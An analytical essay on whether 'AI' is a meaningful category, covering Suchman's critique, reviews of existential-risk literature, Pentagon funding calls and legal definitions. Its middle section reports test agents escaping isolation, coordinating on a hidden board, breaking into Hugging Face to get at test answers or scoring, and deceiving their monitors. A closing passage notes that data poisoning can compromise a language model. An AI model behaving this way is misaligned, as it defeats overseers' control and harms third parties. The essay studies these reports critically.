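The best evidence for the other complaint comes from *AI going rogue?*, in which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about the subject, and at least two of the authors read each of the remaining 81.

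Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers measure AI against human beings, often through games and tests. A considerable proportion also invoke consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. These papers then tend to switch from AI to "artificial general intelligence", which is rarely well defined. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, companies or politics that any such system would depend on. Instead, according to Bareis and colleagues, they treat AI as a "stand-alone 'autonomous' agent" whose abilities keep growing.

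This supports Suchman, but the review mostly reports its findings as "many" or "some", so a reader can't tell how common each assumption is. The review also leaves out most of the preprints, company reports and online essays in which people argue about AI safety. Bareis and colleagues admit that the databases don't cover every scientific view, and they cite an earlier review that found that work outside peer-reviewed journals dominated the debate.

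People who reject the warnings of extinction can also treat AI as one thing. Richards and colleagues argue against them by comparing AI with a species. AI doesn't compete with us for resources, they write, and it "cannot physically hunt us". They add that a superintelligence would presumably want to keep humanity alive because it depends on us. This illustrates Suchman's claim that disputes about AI reinforce its status as a thing that acts, because the sceptics attribute interests to AI when they argue that it is harmless.

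Safety researchers have a good reply: they can state their concern without using the word "AI". OpenAI tested particular models in an environment that it believed was isolated, but copies of them got out and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI has since published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If the next models are better at breaking into computers and supervision doesn't improve at least as fast, a later incident could be much worse. This argument concerns specific models, measurable abilities and observable behaviour. It doesn't assume that the models are conscious or that they are the same kind of thing as a film recommender.

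Some of the papers in the review already avoid the problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from what needs protecting, such as people's lives and property, and leave open which machines count as AI.

The reply does need some category, because nobody can measure a model that doesn't exist yet. But "large models trained in roughly this way" is enough, given how much today's general-purpose models have in common. This category is much narrower than "AI", and researchers can test whether it holds up by seeing if models from different companies misbehave in similar ways. Suchman asks for attention to the specific character and effects of each technique, so she might well welcome this kind of argument.

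One break-in is a reason to expect worse ones, so it is more convincing as evidence for loss of control than for extinction. To argue that later models could kill everyone, a researcher has to explain what those models could do in the physical world, and Richards and colleagues are right to ask who would run the power plants and chip factories.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a useful test case because so many people have described it. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models operating as *agents*, software that uses a model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted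 about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

An August investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that OpenAI's "AI agent" hacked Hugging Face. The singular reduces 700 agents to one and leaves out the hundreds that apparently used the board without joining the attack. This is the sort of simplification one would expect from Suchman's argument.

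The accounts also differ about motive. Hugging Face said the intrusion was an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Storing the answers more securely might stop agents that want the answers, but agents that want to know how they are being graded might go looking in any test, including a safety test. Describing the agents' motives helps predict what they will do next, whether or not they want anything in the way people do.

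Luccioni and LaCroix argue that such language lets companies avoid responsibility. They say that calling the agents "rogue" and "autonomous" made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of the software. But they too find this language hard to avoid. In a footnote, they write that the agents went online "in order to examine datasets", which gives the agents a purpose and makes a break-in sound harmless.

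California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his complaint is a problem for their argument. Throughout it, he describes the models as acting, but he uses this as evidence against the company. In a passage that Boone quotes, the models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI's security was poor. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. He wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and change its practices under a court order.

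The same reasoning applies in dog-bite cases. Everyone agrees that the dog did the biting, and an owner who knew that it bit people is in more trouble for that. The headline of CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) mentions both the rogue agent and the lawsuit against its maker, and few readers will have found this contradictory. A judge still has to decide whether Bonta is right about the facts and the law, but Bonta has shown that one can describe a system as acting and still blame the company that built it.

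OpenAI doesn't blame the agents in its public reply either. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If other labs' models behave similarly, that supports the researchers who expect the problem to continue in later models. Pointing to other labs is also a more promising excuse than calling the agents rogue, because it presents one company's failure to contain its own tests as a general difficulty with AI.

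## What would it mean to make the boundaries of "AI" open to dispute?

Suchman wants a closer look at each technique's "locations, politics, material-semiotic specificity, and effects". *Material-semiotic* is an STS term for studying together what something is made of and what it means to people. For software that reads hospital scans, this would mean finding out which wards use it, who decided to buy it, whose scans the company trained it on, what it flags as suspicious, and what happens to the patients whose scans it flags.

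Another effect Suchman lists is that people go on treating all these techniques as a single controversial object. So she wants researchers to study how people maintain the category "AI" rather than ignore it.

### What the Pentagon asked for

Suchman has since worked on a study of this kind. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined US Department of Defense calls for academics to apply for research money. They started with 46,175 funding calls from a government website, kept the 9,292 from the department, and discarded everything except PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

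To decide which calls to read closely, they built a searchable database and grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which let them follow one funding scheme from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by words that tend to occur together. They didn't try to measure how common each pattern was.

They call one pattern in grant announcements the "one small problem" caveat. The funder praises a technique, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. For example, in a 2021 announcement, the funder credits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, but doubts that it will work on "problems of practical interest". Grant announcements in most fields probably follow this pattern, so we can't learn much about AI from the pattern alone.

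In 2017 and 2018, the calls treated deep learning as unfit for military use. One described its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. From about 2020, the calls presented it as inevitable while still listing its faults. One call from that year justified its optimism about machine learning by citing the "success of autonomous cars on US roads", although these cars were still in limited trials. This illustrates Suchman's worry, because the call used the exaggerated success of one system as evidence for a different one. The inference has some support because both systems use machine learning, but it is weak.

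AI also spread into other subjects. In 2016, the neuroscience section of one fellowship scheme was for research to help soldiers cope with lack of sleep and recover from brain injuries. Later versions were mostly for brain research that would inspire new AI, and for devices that would connect soldiers to AI systems. Widder and colleagues call AI a "durable frame", meaning a standard way of describing problems that lasts for years. But they report that control theory was the frame in the late 2000s and that big data and network science replaced it around 2012, so AI may be replaced too.

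The ban on deep learning is awkward for Suchman's argument because whoever wrote it named the technique they distrusted. General Shanahan was less specific when a reporter asked him to define AI.

Widder and colleagues conclude that the department and the universities enlist each other. Academics fit their proposals to military needs, and officials take up whatever techniques are fashionable in universities. The label "basic research" helps academics think of their work as unconnected to weapons. The calls only show what officials hoped to fund, and Widder and colleagues say that a study of the contracts would add to theirs. They also found the battlefield projects by searching for the keyword "AI", which returned 101 results from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Even people who want to break up the category therefore need it to find their material, and Widder and colleagues could have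 missed a project that used the same techniques under another name.

### Three ways to act on the proposal

The simplest response is to stop using the term. Suchman cites *Artifice and Intelligence*, in which Emily Tucker (2022) announced that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, which Tucker directs, would no longer say "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "machine learning".

Tucker starts from Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". She believes this has come true because companies marketed their products that way, not because the machines improved enough to justify it. She also cites 2021 research by the FrameWorks Institute, which found that people often don't know what AI is but assume it is smarter than they are. Participants knew that a predictive algorithm needs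 good data, but didn't seem to realise that somebody had built the algorithm. Tucker thinks this combination of ignorance and deference suits the companies and governments that use these systems to gain power over people.

The centre adopted four rules:

1. Say what the technology is and how it works. "Face recognition uses artificial intelligence" becomes a sentence about companies that train algorithms on huge sets of images to match faces.
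2. Say what secrecy prevents you from knowing. If a vendor won't explain how its software labels workers' emotions, report that.
3. Name the companies. Some US states check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits through a firm called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching product Rekognition.
4. Attribute actions to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology. "Machine training" is better than "machine learning", for instance.

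The second and third rules are the most useful, because they give readers someone to question and don't depend on how capable the technology is. The fourth, which attributes action only to people, no longer works well. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, so an account that followed this rule would leave out most of what happened. California's lawsuit is clearer because it follows the third rule and breaks the fourth. Tucker also saw no sign that computers would soon pass reliably for people, a claim that was easier to make eight months before ChatGPT came out.

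Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, similarly argue against describing generative AI as if it learned, thought or decided. They also complain that people call everything "AI", though they keep the term "generative AI" for the systems they discuss.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, divide "military AI" by the job each system does, from recommending targets and flying drones to scheduling repairs and answering emails, and ask what can go wrong with each kind. A face recognition system such as Clearview AI's raises concerns about bias and false matches. Software from the company Primer translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. It doesn't depend on what anyone looks like, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Programs that predict when aircraft need repair learn mainly from aircraft that survived,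 because the worst failures often destroy the aircraft and its data.

Suchman doesn't always keep such systems apart. In a short essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, she says that armed forces don't publish enough for anyone to check their targeting systems. She then cites an investigation of predictive policing by The Markup, a news site, which found that fewer than 1 per cent of predictions matched reported crimes. Her essay covers both kinds of system, though the policing result gives some reason to doubt software that predicts which people are dangerous and hardly any to doubt that a drone can recognise a tank.

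But criticisms may transfer more often than Wood and colleagues suggest. The table summarising their survey lists reliability or robustness as a technical challenge for all eleven kinds of use, and data bias for seven. Wood and colleagues could reply that these terms cover different faults, which need different tests. That seems right, but an inspector who knew nothing about a new military system would still have good reason to ask whether it was reliable and whether its data were biased.

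A specific criticism isn't necessarily a good one either. Wood and colleagues point out that a South Korean anti-tank missile was trained on 800,000 images, which would make less than ten hours of video, and ask whether that is enough. Running time is a strange measure, because whether the images are enough depends on how varied they are.

Their most practical suggestion is a template in which policy writers state how the systems work, what they can do, at which step people use them and who is in control. Filled in for a military checkpoint, it might read: "In this report, 'AI' refers to neural networks trained on labelled photographs. We focus on systems that match faces, used to screen travellers, with a soldier confirming each match." This definition keeps the word "AI" but shows where the writer has drawn the boundary, so a reader can object that it leaves out, for example, the software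 that decides whom the soldiers stop. The template may be the best available version of what Suchman wants.

Lee and Ribes (2025), in *Computational Universalism, or, Attending to Relationalities at Scale*, worry about the opposite mistake. They argue that social scientists have organised too much of their research around computing's own categories, such as "data", "algorithm" and "platform", or around sectors such as health and finance. They call these categories "epistemic traps". By studying one object in one sector, researchers overlook how hard engineers work to make the same tools usable everywhere. For example, equations that describe earthquakes have ended up in software that predicts crime, but a report on police software could follow Wood and colleagues' template fully without mentioning that connection.

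Lee and Ribes cite Suchman in support. They complain that critics question a word like "data" and then use it again, often in the next line. They want to stop organising research around such words, but not to ban them, and they keep "computational" partly because it has become "a little drab". They admit that they don't have a full method yet.

Davies and Díaz-Valderrama (2026), in *Attending to 'Computational Universalism'*, discuss that article alongside Suchman's commentary. They quote Suchman on the "misplaced concreteness" of the noun "AI", a phrase from Whitehead that she uses as one would expect. They mostly agree with both texts, but think many researchers already avoid this mistake by studying what people do with algorithms instead of what algorithms are.

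Davies and Díaz-Valderrama recommend studying practices, frictions and events. *Friction*, a term they take from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, is the trouble that arises when something meant to work everywhere is used in a particular place, as when researchers try to combine datasets that different groups built for different purposes. An *event* is a temporary coming together of many elements. On this view, a biological database includes labour laws, ideas about academic excellence and people's home offices as well as the data. Friction looks more useful for Suchman's purposes because it leads researchers to failures that others can check. Almost anything could count as an event, and Davies and Díaz-Valderrama acknowledge that the idea won't suit everyone.

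### Does the wording change what people think?

Disputing what counts as "AI" matters largely because a system's name affects how people judge it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* with software that makes decisions about people. They found that the name affects how complex non-experts think the software is and how much they trust it.

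These experiments came before ChatGPT. Many people now probably think of a chatbot when they read "AI" but not when they read "algorithm", so the same experiments might give different results today. The finding also suggests that the choice of term may affect survey answers. Hoes and Gilardi asked people what "AI" would cause, and they might have got different answers if they had asked about "large language models".

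Tucker's rules would need a different test, because she replaces the label with a description. Researchers could tell one group that AI rejected a job applicant, and tell another group about the vendor, the ten years of hiring records and the cutoff of 50. They could ask both groups who was responsible and what the applicant should do next. If the answers barely differed, there would be much less practical reason to question the figure of AI.

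### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers can't leave the boundary vague in the way a salesperson can, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" in a single long sentence:

| Words in the definition | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| "a machine-based system" | Includes anything that runs on a computer |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Requires some independence from human control, but sets no particular level |
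| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Excludes nothing, because of the word "may"; a model that never changes after release still counts |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Includes goals that a system picks up from its training data as well as goals that programmers write down |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Separates AI from other software |
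| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Gives examples of outputs |
| "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Excludes very little |

Whether software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". According to the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written by people isn't AI, but software that draws conclusions from knowledge people have encoded can be. Suchman's photocopier adviser could be classified either way.

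The Act clearly covers the supermarket's screening program, and it classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. If the chain replaced the program with ten fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone with a year's gap in their employment, the new software would probably fall outside the Act, although the applicant would get the same refusal overnight. The EU's data protection law avoids this problem because it restricts important decisions made solely by automated processing, whatever the technique. If effects matter most, as Suchman's proposal suggests, it is better to draw the boundary around such decisions than around a technique.

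Meeting the definition is only the first step, though, because the Act bans some uses, puts heavy duties on others and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Luccioni and LaCroix's view that rules for "AI" must fail would be more convincing if the law treated every system alike. A legal definition also gives people a way to dispute the boundary. The supermarket can argue in court that its ten rules don't infer anything, and a judge has to give reasons for the ruling.

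The American definition in the U.S. Code is similar, but it requires the objectives to be "human-defined", and it lists the outputs as "predictions, recommendations or decisions", leaving out content, which is what chatbots are best known for producing. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI adopted this definition, as the notes to the U.S. Code show. According to the Congressional Research Service, an order of June 2026 created a narrower category, "covered frontier models", so that the government could oversee the most advanced systems for reasons of cybersecurity.

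On 29 September 2026, another executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that the order didn't change the legal definition. If an agency was using a simple program to sort benefit claims and the program met that definition, it was now called Super Intelligence, though its code and the rules that applied to it stayed the same. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people at almost everything, so an official who wants to warn about such a machine now needs another word for it.

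So a government can rename AI without changing the category's boundary. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that renaming AI will be enough, since the category stayed just as broad under a grander name. Researchers could also use the new name to update Langer and colleagues' work. They could describe the same government software to some people as AI and to others as Super Intelligence, and see whether the second group trusts or fears it more.

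### The case for keeping "AI"

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) wants lawmakers to name particular technologies, noting that their outputs range from a suggested price to a deepfake video and their users from children to police officers. But it still needs a word for the whole group, and proposes "automated systems" because it regards "AI" as a marketing term. The new term doesn't imply intelligence, and it would cover the supermarket's ten rules. It would also cover lifts and washing machines, so a law using it would need its own list of exceptions.

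Wood and colleagues came to accept the umbrella term "AI", at least for some purposes. In a February 2026 draft, they wrote that "at no point" should anyone discuss or regulate AI as such. In the version published in May, they changed "at no point" to "in general" and added that the term may be unavoidable at the highest level of law. They still want people to stop using the term as soon as the discussion turns to a particular system or problem.

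People outside government need a common word too. "Pollution" covers soot, sewage and noise, which have different causes and remedies, but campaigners can still use the word to find allies, and regulators can set a separate limit for each. Someone turned down for a job by one program and someone turned down for a loan by another may likewise want to campaign together, and the word "AI" helps them find each other. However, many people believe that AI is something like a single thing with plans of its own, and nobody believes that about pollution.

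General-purpose models are the strongest reason to keep a broad category, though it needn't be as broad as "AI". Wood and colleagues describe Ask Sage, a service that offers US government employees language models for writing code, buying supplies, checking compliance and analysing data. Ask Sage doesn't fit neatly into a scheme that sorts systems by use. They also cite research showing that as few as 250 documents planted in the training data can compromise a language model. If that happened to a model behind Ask Sage, the fault could affect the code, the purchases and the compliance checks. An inspector responsible for only one of these might fix the problem there without ever examining the model.
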